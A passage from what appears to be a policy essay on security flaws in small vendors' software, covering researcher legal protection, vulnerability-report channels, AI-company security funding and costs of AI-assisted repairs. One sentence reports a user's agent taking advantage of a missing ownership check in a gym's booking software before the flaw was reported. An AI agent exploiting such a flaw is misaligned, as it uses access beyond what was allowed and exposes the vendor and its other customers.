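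However, the Polish results don't include missing ownership checks as a category of flaw, and a scanner that can't log in would seldom find one. A public scheme could invite small vendors to supply test accounts and permission, then run the test for free. This would be slower than scanning from outside, but testing one vendor's server could protect all its client firms.

People who find such flaws by accident also need a safe way to report them. Andrew told the gym's software company about the missing check only after his agent had taken advantage of it, and a more cautious customer might have kept quiet. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main hacking statute, but this doesn't prevent private lawsuits. Belgium went further in 2023 and gave legal protection to researchers who meet certain conditions,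 including reporting the flaw promptly and doing no more than they need to prove it exists.

The law can deny such protection to people who demand money or experiment on real customers, two groups vendors may worry it would shelter. It could protect researchers who use only accounts they control and, separately, users who promptly report something their agent did by mistake. Small vendors get free information about flaws this way, provided they publish an address for reports. Protection doesn't make a vendor act on a report, as the 48-day exposure at Lovable showed, so a deadline for repair would also be useful.

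AI companies have begun to fund some security work. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, offered up to $100 million in model usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Its launch partners were mostly large technology companies and other major institutions. Small vendors may benefit indirectly when their products rely on the same open-source code, but securing that code won't fix flaws in a vendor's own software, such as a missing ownership check in a booking system.

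AI tools could allow a fund to pay for more repairs. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, competing systems found 54 planted flaws in open-source programs and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Ownership flaws may cost more to repair, because someone has to state the firm's rules before a tool can test them. At $10,000 per repair, $4 million would pay for repairs to 400 booking products. Such a fund could favour small vendors with many client firms and require each vendor to pay part of the cost, so that vendors that can afford their own repairs have less reason to wait for a grant.
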